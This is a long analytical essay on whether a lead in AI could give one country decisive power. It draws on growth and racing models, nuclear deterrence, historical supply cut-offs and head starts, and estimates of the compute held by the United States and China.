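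If countries trade, one country would need more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else, because the others could form a larger bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. But no country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would be expensive. The United States, for example, would have to reproduce ASML's chipmaking machines.

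Forethought considers copying the most serious objection. American companies would want to sell AI services to German factories, which already have workers and machines, and those factories would build the new robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block profitable exports. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

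The German example also depends on competition among AI companies. A single supplier could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, while several would have to compete on price. A lasting monopoly would need control of chips or a technical lead that kept growing. High training costs would not be enough, although AI can look like a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can supply more cheaply than several, because training a model is expensive and copying it costs almost nothing. Every answer takes compute, so one company could serve the whole world only if it had enough chips. Rivals that can copy its methods also avoid some of the research costs.

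*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, models how one bloc could increase its lead even if its technology kept leaking to the other. In the model, wide use of AI produces experience that improves it, and better AI encourages wider use. In one example, both effects have a strength of 0.9, while the leads in technology and in use each shrink by about 20% a year. The feedback (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) is far stronger than the erosion (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so the lead grows. In another example, the feedback is 0.005 and the erosion is 0.0625, so the follower catches up. A hardware shortage can slow the leader, but it can also protect the leader's position, because the richer bloc can spend more on expanding its supply.

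Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In 2,024 of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those included AI that accelerated its own improvement. These figures don't show how likely such a future is. Sytsma drew the strength of self-improvement evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five in eight of all the simulations had a positive value.

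Sytsma tested a strong attempt to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and technical progress, starting when the leader's income was already five times the follower's. The attempt prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of the cases with self-accelerating AI, but it worked much better when the lead came from wider use and reinvestment. A follower hoping to stop the leader with a supply cut-off would therefore have to act before the gap became large, when it would know least about whether the lead would grow.

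### Nuclear deterrence and the incentive to strike first

Even a far richer country may be unable to give orders to a rival that has nuclear weapons. To do so, it would have to destroy the weapons before launch, stop the order to use them, or shoot down the missiles. Aschenbrenner believed superintelligence would make this possible. According to Amadori and colleagues, he wrote that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" and imagined robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

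Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees and expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence. If a rival had ten submarines at sea and the leader had a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the leader would have a 60% chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99% chance for each, it would have a one in ten chance of missing at least one, and a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads. A cyberattack on the rival's command system would face a similar problem if the rival kept backup systems disconnected from outside networks.

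Some people reply that humans can't judge what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare speculation about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on submarines for ever, but it also means the leader can't be sure of success, and it could lose several cities if an attempt failed. Interceptors and ocean sensors also take time to build, even if AI designs them within hours, and rivals could see much of the construction.

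The size of the lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Those who expect a decisive advantage often assume that some level gives power over everyone at the level below, but it might take level 30 to gain that power over a rival at level 15. A one-level lead would then be a poor basis for world domination, though a country might still use it to win a smaller conflict.

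Rivals could also act before the race is decided. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a government that fears permanent defeat to consider sabotage or missile strikes on data centres. Rendall and colleagues are less certain, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research would be extraordinarily dangerous. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a smaller shift in the balance of power than a rival's superintelligence would cause.

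This creates a problem for anyone who wants to win by racing, because the more convincing the argument that AI could give someone a decisive advantage, the more reason rivals have to attack before anyone obtains one. Rivals could also act on a mistaken belief. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country might put its nuclear forces on a hair trigger merely because it thought AI had revealed their locations.

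### Trading safety for speed

The last step of the argument assumes that the winner can control its AI. A race makes that harder if careful testing takes time. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its progress equals its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the most progress builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

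A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the team's enmity. This means a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and both have an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses full safety, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning that way is worth almost 0.8 to the follower, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win, so it takes the risk. The leader has to reduce its safety until the follower no longer gains by undercutting it, which happens at 0.4 (the lead divided by the enmity). The probability of a disaster is then 60%, although both teams would have preferred a safe victory by either side.

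The table gives the average probability of a disaster when chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

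More enmity and more teams both increase the danger. Information about capabilities also increases it, compared with complete ignorance, because a team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. But when enmity is 0.5, the race is safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. The danger falls if differences in skill matter more than the time teams save by cutting corners.

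These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the teams choose once, cannot make agreements and cannot inspect each other. The model still helps assess Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead would give America time to make its AI safe. In the two-team example, a lead of 0.5 would let the leader choose full safety. A supply shock that reduced a lead from 0.4 to 0.2 would raise the risk of disaster from 20% to 60%, while one that hit only the follower would lower the risk. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would use its lead to make AI safe, noting that the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human goals.

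Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is a mistake even from a selfish point of view. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because a race would increase the risk of nuclear war, misuse and loss of control. For instance, if AI development went twice as fast, safety researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaced it.

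That change alone doesn't refute the case for racing, since 1 is still better than 0 and 4 is better than 3, so the case against racing depends on their other two arguments. If being first probably wouldn't bring world domination, the prize for racing alone could fall below 3, and each country would do better to hold back as long as the other did. And if one country's decision to race makes the other race as well, the realistic choice is between 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. Both arguments are weaker for a government that is certain its rival will race whatever happens, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what such a government should do.

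Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers into three: a rival might overtake the country that started the race, the race might cause a war, or humanity might lose control of AI. Earlier arms races did not pose the third danger, which would leave no country as the winner. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States and China work together on safety research, which might succeed even if broader agreements failed. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, such research would reduce how much progress a team gives up for safety. Halving that amount in the two-team example would let the leader raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8 without losing the race.

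## What supply cut-offs and head starts decided in earlier contests

Countries have often tried to win a contest by cutting off one of a rival's supplies or by being first with a new technology. In most of the cases below, losing a supply raised costs or changed the timing of events but not who won, and rivals matched new weapons within a few years. Exceptions include German fuel in 1944 and American stealth aircraft, and the reasons for them are more useful for judging the AI race than the usual outcome.

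### Why losing a supply often does less damage than expected

In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), the economist Mancur Olson examined how Britain, which depended heavily on imported food, got through blockades in the Napoleonic Wars and two world wars without a famine. Before the Second World War, the British got nearly two-thirds of their calories from abroad, according to a commentary on Olson's work at VoxEU, an economics website. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first months of the war, yet the average person ate about as many calories as before. Farmers grew more food, and the government rationed luxuries but not bread or potatoes during the war.

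Olson concluded that few goods are essential in themselves, because necessity depends on "the type of use". A rich country uses even wheat or steel for many things it can give up. When a supply shrinks, people use less of it, replace it with something else, or move what is left from unimportant uses to important ones. Olson added that this argument works best for a wealthy economy that loses only part of its supply, so that enough remains for the essential uses.

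Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs firms use when their relative price changes by 1%. If gas becomes 10% more expensive relative to other inputs, and factories respond by using 0.5% less gas for each worker and machine, the elasticity is 0.05. An elasticity of zero means that firms can't replace any gas, however expensive it becomes, just as a bicycle maker can't replace a missing wheel with a second frame.

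Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, show how much this number matters, using a standard formula for a country's output:

Y = [α^(1/σ) × G^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, G is gas, X is all other inputs, α is the share of gas in costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. In their example, gas makes up 1% of costs and the country loses 20% of its gas. Output falls by 20% if σ is 0, 2.7% if σ is 0.05, and 0.2% if σ is 1. The table applies the same formula to deeper cuts.

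| Gas lost | Output lost, elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.05 | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 18% | 0.7% |

A little flexibility prevents most of the damage from a small cut but much less of the damage from a deep one, which fits Olson's limits. The damage also depends on the input's share of costs. If gas made up half of all costs, a 20% cut with an elasticity of 0.05 would reduce output by 17%. An AI company spends a large part of its budget on compute, so it is closer to that case than Germany was with gas.

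Elasticities are also higher for whole economies than for single factories, and they rise with time. Nobody can convert a glass furnace from gas to oil overnight, but German firms did it when they had more time. Even if no furnace could run without gas, a country could import glass. An engineer may therefore be right that a factory cannot replace an input, even when the country can do without it.

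### Russian gas, 2022

Germany's loss of Russian gas is a good test of this reasoning because economists published their forecasts beforehand. Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia and had no import terminal of its own for liquefied gas. In March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a group including Moll and Schularick argued that Germany could manage without Russian energy. In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues estimated the cost at between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. Their most pessimistic calculation, which assumed 30% less gas and an elasticity of 0.1, gave a loss of 2.2%. They rounded this up to 3% because their model left out falling demand and trouble in the financial system.

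Many Germans found the forecast reckless. The chief executive of the chemical company BASF asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

Russia then cut off the gas itself, reducing deliveries through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline in June 2022 and stopping them at the end of August. Moll and colleagues found that Germany used about 20% less gas than usual between July 2022 and March 2023, with industry saving 26% and households 17%. Imports from other countries, including American liquefied gas that arrived through Dutch terminals, replaced much of the remaining shortfall. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but total industrial production declined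 only slightly because other firms could buy gas-intensive materials abroad. GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022 as a whole, but shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Germany adjusted within one winter, at a much lower cost than the pessimists had predicted.

This test was slightly easier than the forecast had assumed, because gas use fell by 20%, not 30%. With an elasticity of 0.1, the formula gives a loss of only 0.7% for a 20% cut. Moll and Schularick were also judging their own prediction, and growth figures can't show how the economy would have done with Russian gas. But the forecast of a 12% loss could only have been right if Germany had otherwise been on course to grow by about 12%, which is implausible.

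In *The “Baqaee-Farhi Approach” and a Russian Gas Embargo*, written for the German trade unions' research foundation, Geerolf (2023) still objects that the method was strongly biased towards small effects. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, Hassan (2023) accepts the forecast but adds that it depended on good policy, since it assumed high prices would give people a reason to save gas. If the government had hidden the higher price from consumers, the shortage could have been much worse.

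### German nitrates, 1914

About half the nitrogen that Germany used in 1913 came from Chilean saltpetre, a mined nitrate that farmers spread on fields and manufacturers turned into explosives. In 1903 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned that a country able to block Chile's few harbours would leave its opponent almost incapable of fighting, according to Travis (2015) in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*. Britain gained that ability on 8 December 1914, when the Royal Navy destroyed a German squadron near the Falkland Islands. Britain then controlled the trade, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. The Belgian army had left more than 20,000 tons of saltpetre behind at Antwerp, about as much as German explosives makers needed in November 1914 alone.

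Germany escaped because its chemical industry already knew how to take nitrogen from the air. In the Haber–Bosch process, a factory passes nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst at high temperature and very high pressure to make ammonia, which another process can turn into nitric acid for explosives. Fritz Haber demonstrated the method to BASF in July 1909. BASF then spent four years finding a cheap catalyst and designing steel vessels that wouldn't burst, and opened its first ammonia factory, at Oppau, in September 1913. The factory's output rose from 20 tons a day to 80 by January 1916. Germany also expanded an older method, which makes calcium cyanamide by heating calcium carbide in nitrogen. The government ordered two big cyanamide works in March 1915, and both were producing by the end of that year. Travis reports that by the end of the war cyanamide production was more than twenty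 times its 1914 level.

Germany took about a year to replace Chilean nitrates on a large scale. The government put explosives ahead of fertiliser, which left farmers short of nitrogen. Losing the nitrates made the war harder for Germany and did not decide it, but came close to doing so. If the war had broken out in 1909, the Haber–Bosch process would still have been a laboratory apparatus less than a metre high.

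### American rubber, 1941

The United States started from a weaker position, losing about 90% of its natural rubber supply when Japan captured the plantations of Malaya and the Dutch East Indies in early 1942. It used roughly 600,000 tons of rubber a year and had about a million tons in stock, but had made only about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941. Dearborn Schools' *Rationing Article* (2016), a school history text, describes how Americans soon ran short of tyres for cars, trucks and tractors.

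The government began by reducing demand. It rationed tyres, collected scrap rubber and set a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour. It also rationed petrol nationwide, mainly to save tyres by limiting driving. Meanwhile it paid for synthetic rubber plants, and competing companies shared their methods and agreed on a common recipe. Production reached about 230,000 tons in 1943 and more than 750,000 tons in 1944.

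The United States took two to three years to replace the lost rubber, much longer than Germany needed to get through its first winter without Russian gas. The stockpile and reduced civilian use covered the gap. Every truck and aircraft needed rubber, and losing the supply was expensive and inconvenient, but it did not change the result of the war and had no obvious effect on its length.

### Japanese oil, 1941

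Japan imported over 90% of its oil, and 85% of those imports came from the United States, according to CIMSEC, a group that studies naval affairs. In late July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the US government froze Japanese assets and stopped oil exports to Japan. The Dutch East Indies also cut off supplies. *Hitler Missed the Tanker*, a Time article from that period, estimated that Japan had lost 31 to 33 million of the 45 million barrels it used each year, or about 70%.

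Substitutes could not cover a loss that large. Japan made only about 3 million barrels of synthetic fuel a year, and its navy couldn't run without oil. The wartime American planning document *Requirements for Air Ascendancy* put Japan's reserves at a year's supply or somewhat more. Every month that Japan spent negotiating left it with less fuel for a war. Within five months of the embargo, it had attacked Pearl Harbor and begun its conquest of the East Indies, where it could take oil by force. *Oil Logistics in the Pacific War* calls oil a crucial factor, and perhaps the most important one, in Japan's decision to go to war.

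The conquest replaced part of the lost supply for a while. Financial History (2020) reports that tankers were bringing Japan 1.75 million barrels of oil a month in August 1943, a little over half its 1940 import rate. American submarines then attacked the shipping lanes, and deliveries fell to 300,000 barrels a month by October 1944 and had nearly stopped by April 1945.

The embargo brought the war forward but didn't decide it. The submarine campaign did more to defeat Japan, since it left Japanese ships and aircraft without fuel, but by then the United States was also building far more of both than Japan could. The embargo also backfired, because the American government had hoped to restrain Japan without fighting. The more completely a cut-off works, and the fewer peaceful substitutes it leaves, the stronger the target's reason to use force while its stocks last.

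### German ball bearings and German fuel, 1943–1945

Ball bearings looked like an ideal target for Allied bombers because almost every machine with moving parts needed them, and factories around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's supply. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked the town. By September, production there had fallen to 35% of its earlier level, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a team that examined German factories and records at the end of the war. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers. They could not sustain such losses and did not return for four months.

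Germany used the time to give one official unlimited authority to requisition workers and materials, move production to scattered sites and repair machine tools that had survived better than the buildings around them. Manufacturers drew on large stocks and redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing. Olson noted that many German machines had ball bearings where plain bearings would do, so engineers could save the ball bearings for machines that needed them. Bearing production was back to its old level by autumn 1944. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

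Fuel was different. Thirteen synthetic plants made nearly all of Germany's aviation petrol. Oil had been scarce throughout the war, so there was little waste to cut, and the plants were huge connected complexes that Germany could not easily split up and move. The Allies also kept attacking them. Leuna, the largest, was partly working again ten days after the first raid in May 1944, but the Allies attacked it 22 times over the following year and held its average production to 9% of capacity. Output from all the synthetic plants fell from 316,000 tons a month before the campaign to 17,000 tons in September 1944.

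Germany never replaced this fuel. In December 1944 it launched its last big offensive in the west without enough petrol, counting on capturing Allied supplies, and many tanks ran dry. In early 1945 Soviet troops overran 1,200 German tanks stranded without fuel. The attacks also reduced supplies of nitrogen for explosives and of synthetic rubber, since factories made both from the plants' by-products. Germany was already losing on both fronts when the campaign began, so the fuel shortage probably shortened the war rather than deciding who won it.

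The most useful comparison among the cut-offs is between bearings and fuel, because the same air forces attacked Germany's supplies of both within a year. Germany had large stocks of bearings and many unimportant uses for them, and the attackers gave it time to recover. It had none of these advantages with fuel. Like bearings, AI chips have many uses that companies could give up, from free chatbots to novelty videos, and in a shortage companies could move compute to research or military work. Like fuel, chips come from plants that are hard to replace, and chip factories are even harder to move or rebuild than oil plants. But installed chips keep working, while fuel can be burned only once, and this difference favours whoever loses the supply.

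### Head starts that rivals soon matched

Being first with a technology has given countries leads of very different lengths.

| Technology | Leader's first | Rival's first | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | HMS Dreadnought, Britain, December 1906 | Nassau, Germany, October 1909 | Just under 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | Test in New Mexico, July 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 | 4 years |
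| Stealth combat aircraft | F-117, United States, 1983 | J-20, China, 2017 | About 34 years |
| EUV lithography machines | First machines shipped to chipmakers by ASML, Netherlands, 2010 | No rival sells one | 16 years so far |

HMS Dreadnought carried ten heavy guns of the same size, while earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It made every older battleship much less valuable, including those in Britain's own fleet, which was the largest in the world. Germany could therefore compete in the new type without having to match decades of British shipbuilding. Several navies had already been moving towards the same design, and any country with big shipyards and gun factories could copy it. Britain kept its superiority by building more ships year after year, and being first had little to do with it. When war began in August 1914, Britain had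 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers against Germany's 17.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended sooner than American intelligence had predicted. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Spies had helped, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory who passed on details of the plutonium bomb. Soviet engineers copied the design closely. But the most valuable secret, that an atomic bomb could work, became public when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

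During those four years of nuclear monopoly, the United States had a lead that looks as if it could have become permanent. But it had only nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and few aircraft equipped to carry them. Stalin tightened his control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin despite the monopoly. A few prominent people wanted Washington to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it got its own bomb, but President Truman rejected a preventive war. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, though nobody can prove whether it did. It did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union, partly because the weapons were few and partly because the government was unwilling to use them for that purpose.

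*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives an example from AI research. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it had made o1, but the release showed other companies that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own.

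### Why the leads in stealth and EUV lasted

The United States took the lead in stealth aircraft even though the basic idea was public. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published the key theory, on how the edges of an object scatter radar waves, in 1962. The US Air Force translated it, and engineers at Lockheed used it to design an aircraft that radar could hardly detect. The difficult part was building one that also flew well, which took precise shaping, special coatings, powerful computers and production workers who could keep tiny gaps and rough spots out of the surface.

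Andrea and Mauro Gilli compared the dreadnought with modern stealth fighters in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). In their account, Germany could imitate the dreadnought quickly because its shipyards and steelworks already had most of the necessary skills. A modern fighter combines so many specialised systems that China struggled to match American fighters even after years of industrial espionage. The Soviet collapse in 1991 also helped the United States keep its lead, because the Soviet Union had been the rival most likely to build a stealth aircraft in the 1990s and Russia had little money for new fighters.

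EUV machines are even harder to copy. Inside each one, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, producing a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Extremely smooth mirrors, made by the German company Zeiss, direct that light onto the wafer. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, once the leaders in lithography, gave up on building production EUV machines. ASML kept going through years of delays with money from its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC, and chipmakers only began using EUV for large-scale production around 2019. There was little room for a second supplier, because a handful of chipmakers buy all the machines and a newcomer would have to spend billions before selling anything. The Dutch government has also kept ASML from exporting EUV machines to China, so Chinese engineers can't take one apart to study it.

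Arbel and Tokson attribute both leads to industrial capacity, heavy investment and tacit manufacturing knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. They think AI is different because its advances leak easily to rivals. This is largely true of AI methods, though running a training job on tens of thousands of chips also takes experience that no paper conveys. It is much less true of the hardware. The history suggests that a lead in models will be short and a lead in making chips could be long. Most of the lasting power would then go to the companies that control the chip factories and chipmaking machines, which are mostly outside the United States and China.

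### Jeffrey Ding's argument that adoption matters more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies like electricity or the computer, which can improve almost every industry but take decades to do so. The country that spreads such a technology most widely across its economy grows faster for a long time and ends up more powerful, so he thinks that asking which country invented it first is usually the wrong question. The spread depends less on top scientists than on large numbers of ordinary engineers, common technical standards and close contact between universities and companies. An older theory holds instead that a country rises by dominating a fast-growing new industry, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, and collecting the profits before others catch up.

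Ding's evidence comes mainly from three periods. In the first industrial revolution, France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had many more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair iron machinery, so machines spread through more British industries. Around 1900, Germany dominated the chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States was behind in chemistry but adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories, and it became the leading economic power. In the 1980s, Japan overtook the United States in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the world's leading economy, but it never did. Ding attributes this to American companies using computers in more parts of the economy and American universities training far more software engineers.

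Germany's lead in chemistry let it replace the nitrates it had imported as Chilean saltpetre within about a year, which its enemies could not have done. But that lead didn't make Germany the strongest economy or save it from losing a long war against a coalition with more resources.

Three periods are a small sample, and economic historians have other explanations for each. Robert Allen argues that British manufacturers adopted machines early because British wages were high and coal was cheap, so replacing workers with engines paid off sooner than in France. Gavin Wright found that American industrial exports around 1900 relied heavily on the country's abundant minerals. Japan's long slump after 1990 followed a crash in property and share prices, which would have hurt growth however many programmers the country had. General-purpose technologies are also easier to recognise afterwards. People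 in 1900 could not be sure machine tools would matter more than dyes. A theory that sorts technologies with hindsight will tend to fit the past better than it predicts the future.

Ding's theory also concerns economic growth over decades, so it does little to explain what would happen if one side gained a military advantage in two years and used it. Even its emphasis on skilled workers may fit AI less well than earlier technologies, because AI can do some of the engineering needed to adopt it. A country short of programmers can now rent AI in a data centre to do some of their work, without first spending years training people, as it would have had to in 1985. That would make adoption faster and more dependent on compute.

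If Ding is right about AI, a short interruption in chip supplies would matter mainly by leading companies to give up on AI or settle on a rival's technology, since those decisions can outlast the shortage.

### What these comparisons cannot show

The cases are few and not independent. Germany lost the supply in four of them (nitrates, bearings, synthetic fuel and gas). It was a rich country with outstanding chemists and engineers, the kind of country Olson expected to cope. Poorer countries have suffered much more from blockades, so a survey that included them would look less reassuring.

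Historians also pick their cases knowing how they ended. Schweinfurt is famous because the raids disappointed the people who planned them. Stealth and EUV appear in discussions of lasting leads because those leads lasted, while many other promising head starts have been forgotten, along with the companies that had them. Counting successes and failures among well-known examples therefore doesn't give the probability that the next cut-off will fail or the next lead will last. No one can rerun these contests without the loss either, so the claim that rubber had no obvious effect on the length of the war, for instance, rests on judgement.

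Most of the cut-offs also happened during long wars between large coalitions, so a side that lost an input had years to replace it. American synthetic rubber would have come too late if the war had ended in 1942 instead of 1945. A race to build a particular AI system might not leave that much time.

Finally, none of these technologies could improve itself. Machine tools helped make better machine tools, and engineers design new chips on computers, but people did the inventing, at a pace rivals could follow. If AI systems take over AI research, a delay of a few months could set one side back more than any delay in these cases did. AI might also help a country find substitutes for a missing input far faster than BASF's chemists, who ran more than two thousand tests to find their iron catalyst. Arbel and Tokson expect rivals to catch up even if AI improves itself, unless the gains are exponential.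 The earlier contests can't settle whether that is right, because they all depended on human inventors.

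## Whether computing power decides who leads

A developer needs a great deal of compute to compete in AI, but other things explain much of who leads among those that have it. If compute alone decided the lead, anyone could predict the winner by counting chips, and a long enough interruption in one side's deliveries would change the result. Leading American developers have about ten times as much compute as China's, a gap of roughly two and a half years of growth, but the best American models are only about six to nine months ahead.

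### The argument for compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in 2025 that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". Anthropic made much the same argument in May 2026. Models have improved for over a decade as developers used more compute, and Anthropic attributes most of the improvement to compute.

Developers can also get better models from the same chips by finding better training methods, but they need compute to find them. A company with more chips can test more ideas in a week and gains more from each success. If a new method doubles training efficiency, a company with 100,000 chips gains the equivalent of 100,000 more, while a company with 10,000 gains 10,000. Anthropic therefore calls better algorithms "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it".

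Critics often reply that China has more talent. The AI Futures Project accepts, for the sake of argument, that China might eventually have two to four times as much research talent as the United States. It still thinks this would hardly matter, partly because OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. The group's own numbers suggest a larger effect. It estimates that 1,000 times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, twice as many researchers would make progress 1.4 times as fast, and four times as many, 1.9 times. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the same 1.9 figure for a laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute. On these rough figures, a fourfold advantage in talent would be worth about as much as a 3.5-fold advantage in compute.

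China probably doesn't have a fourfold advantage, though, because American companies recruit worldwide, including from China. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher salaries and for access to much more compute. A country short of chips may therefore lose researchers too.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly concludes that chips are the main American advantage, by ruling out other candidates. Much like ARI, it thinks China at least equals the United States in trained scientists, energy and data, and it adds that DeepSeek has matched American companies' efficiency.

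But this list leaves out money. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to spend just over $53 billion in three years. Money buys researchers and specially made training data as well as chips, so some of the apparent effect of compute may be an effect of money. However, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview quoted by TIME that money had never been the problem for his company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

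### Counting the compute on each side

In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones and paying around 60% more for the same compute because of export controls, so they were buying less than a sixth as much compute.

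Newer estimates show a wider gap. In a December 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, Pilz and Khan project an average of 1.37 million B300 equivalents for the top five American developers and 130,000 for the top five Chinese ones. They put the ratio at about 10 to 1, with an 80% interval from 6 to 18.

They also count compute by the nationality of whoever uses it, wherever the chips are, and find an American advantage of about 8 to 1. By this count, Chinese firms have about 2 million B300 equivalents and rent roughly a third of them, about 670,000, from data centres abroad.

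A count by location gives a different result, because it credits a rented server in Malaysia to Malaysia. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The user matters more than the location for predicting who will build the best model, but both matter for predicting the effect of a supply shock, since a tenant can lose access to installed chips overnight. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, reports that on 16 November 2026 the US government announced a rule to stop data centres abroad from providing advanced compute to companies headquartered in China. If Chinese firms lost all 670,000 and found no replacement, the national ratio would rise from 8:1 to 12:1.

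These counts can be wrong because companies keep many of their purchases and rental contracts secret, and smugglers don't report their sales. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That is probably several hundred thousand chips, so a count that missed them would noticeably understate China's total.

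B300 equivalents measure only theoretical speed, so they may also understate the American advantage in serving customers. American companies own more of the newest chips, which are especially good at running finished models. And a total doesn't show how a company uses its compute. Two developers with a million B300 equivalents each are in very different positions if one uses 20% of them for research and the other uses 60%.

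### Converting a compute ratio into months

A ratio of 10 to 1 sounds decisive, but compute grows so fast that time can be a more useful measure. A simple formula makes the conversion:

lead in time = doubling time × log2(ratio)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings that separate the two sides. A tenfold lead is about 3.3 doublings, or about 30 months if each doubling takes nine months. Nine months is Epoch AI's doubling time for new capacity, and it applies to the installed stock only if growth has been steady.

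| Comparison | American to Chinese ratio | Months of growth at a nine-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered to each country since 2022 (Bogaart and colleagues) | 7.2 to 1 | 26 |
| All compute by nationality of user (Pilz and Khan) | 8 to 1 | 27 |
| Average of the top five developers (Pilz and Khan) | 10 to 1 | 30 |
| One leading laboratory in each country (Parrack) | 3.5 to 1 | 16 |
| OpenAI against all Chinese compute (Pilz and Khan) | 0.9 to 1 | China ahead by about 1 |

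Measuring the lead in doublings also makes it less sensitive to errors in the count. Pilz and Khan's interval runs from 6 to 18, a threefold range, but the lead varies only between 23 and 38 months. For the same reason, a short supply shock changes little. A three-month halt in American deliveries alone would reduce a 30-month lead to 27 months.

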